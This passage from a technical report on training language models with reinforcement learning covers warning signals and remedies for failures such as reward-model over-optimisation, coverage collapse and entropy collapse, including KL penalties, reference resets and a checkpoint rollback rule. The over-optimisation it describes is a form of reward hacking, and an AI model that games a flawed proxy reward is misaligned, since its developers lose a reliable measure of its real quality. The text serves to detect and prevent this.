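This may be due more to the design of the experiments than to the signals. Most of the researchers wanted to explain or prevent a failure, so they did not need to measure how early a warning came. A proper test would set the warning threshold in advance, measure true quality at every checkpoint and repeat the run with several seeds. It would also count false alarms, because an early warning is of little use if it also appears in half of the runs that turn out well.

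For now, the most dependable early warning comes from measuring quality directly on a sample of answers, often enough to catch the point where it starts to fall. Such measurements let Gao and colleagues predict a quality curve in advance. Measuring a chatbot's quality this way would require people or a much better reward model, and for a maths model someone would have to read the steps.

### Limits, penalties, resets and rollbacks

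The simplest response is to stop after a fixed number of steps, as BuPO does by running its inner phase for 20 or 30. This requires no warning signal, but finding the right limit takes trial runs, and the limit may not suit another model or layer. Erring on the short side makes sense because stopping BuPO's inner phase too early would at worst give up a gain of a few points, far less than Qwen3-4B lost when the phase ran too long.

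Another response is a KL penalty. In their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In the *InfoRM* experiments, a stronger penalty made training with an ordinary reward model more stable, but weights above 0.001 reduced final performance.

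Coverage collapse reveals another limit of the penalty. To let the model get close to the maximum reward, the penalty has to be weak, and Huang and colleagues show that a weak one pulls back strongly only after the best answer has almost vanished. Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but keep resetting its reference to the most recent model. If training solved each stage exactly, the model after $t$ stages would be

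$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The probability of the best answer then rises at every stage. In the example with 102 answers and $\eta = 1$, it would reach 48% after ten stages, whereas plain REINFORCE drove it down to 2%. Real training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that small enough errors are harmless, though their full guarantees cover only a simple kind of model in which training adjusts weights on fixed features.

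Resetting the reference is risky when the reward is a flawed proxy, because a fixed reference limits how far the model can drift in total, while a moving one limits only how fast it drifts. The theorem assumes that the reward is right. When people can't fully trust the reward model, resetting removes the protection against over-optimisation. A developer could wait for an independent check of quality before resetting the reference.

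Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model during training addresses the cause of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this $k$ times would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the true reward. At the peak of the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.27. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which nobody has established.

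A rollback rule accepts that the alarm will be late. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used one in October 2026 to train a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images. They watch moving averages of entropy, $\bar H$, and of the answers' scores, $\bar a$, over a window of $w$ updates. The rule triggers when

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

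for several checks in a row, where $u$ is the current update and the two $\delta$s are thresholds. In words, entropy has fallen sharply while the score has stayed flat. Requiring both conditions avoids stopping a run in which entropy falls because the model is learning.

After a trigger, the program restores the model and the optimiser from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. It then raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the main run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation accuracy ended higher than when the original run continued unchanged.

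The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run. Tang and colleagues changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so either change could have caused it, and a second attempt from the same checkpoint might have gone better by chance. They also don't give values for the window or the thresholds.

The rule triggers only after progress has stopped, but it is still useful because a developer can undo the damage by returning to a saved checkpoint. Going back five steps in that run would waste about two hours of generation. The same approach would suit inner-layer training. A developer who saved Qwen3-4B every ten steps could wait for accuracy to fall and then return to an earlier version. They would not have to rely on GRPO to repair the model, which it failed to do after 50 inner steps.

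Each kind of failure needs its own trigger, though. This one would not suit inner-layer training, because entropy rose and the reward fell in the layer 6 run, so neither condition would have held. It would also miss an over-optimised reward model, because the measured reward keeps rising.

### Reading the signals together

The following table combines the evidence so far. Nobody has tested it as a diagnostic tool, and where a study did not measure a signal, the entry is an inference. KL divergence is measured from the starting model, and perplexity is the trained model's perplexity on a fixed set of human-written passages.

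| Reward | Entropy | KL divergence | Perplexity | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Rises slowly | Steady or slightly up | Ordinary progress, or coverage collapse | Sample many answers to hard problems |
| Rises | Either way | Keeps rising | Rises | Specialisation, or an over-optimised reward model | Have people rate a sample of answers |
| Flat | Falls sharply | Rises | Either way | The model has stopped exploring too early | Roll back and encourage more variety |
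| Flat and very low | Steady | Steady | Steady | Every answer fails, so training has no signal | Count the groups with both right and wrong answers |
| Falls | Rises | Rises | Rises | Damage to the full policy, as with IPA on layer 6 | Stop and restore an earlier checkpoint |
| Falls | Low or normal | Rises | May not change | Repetition, as with IPA on layer 35 | Check answer length and the share of different words |
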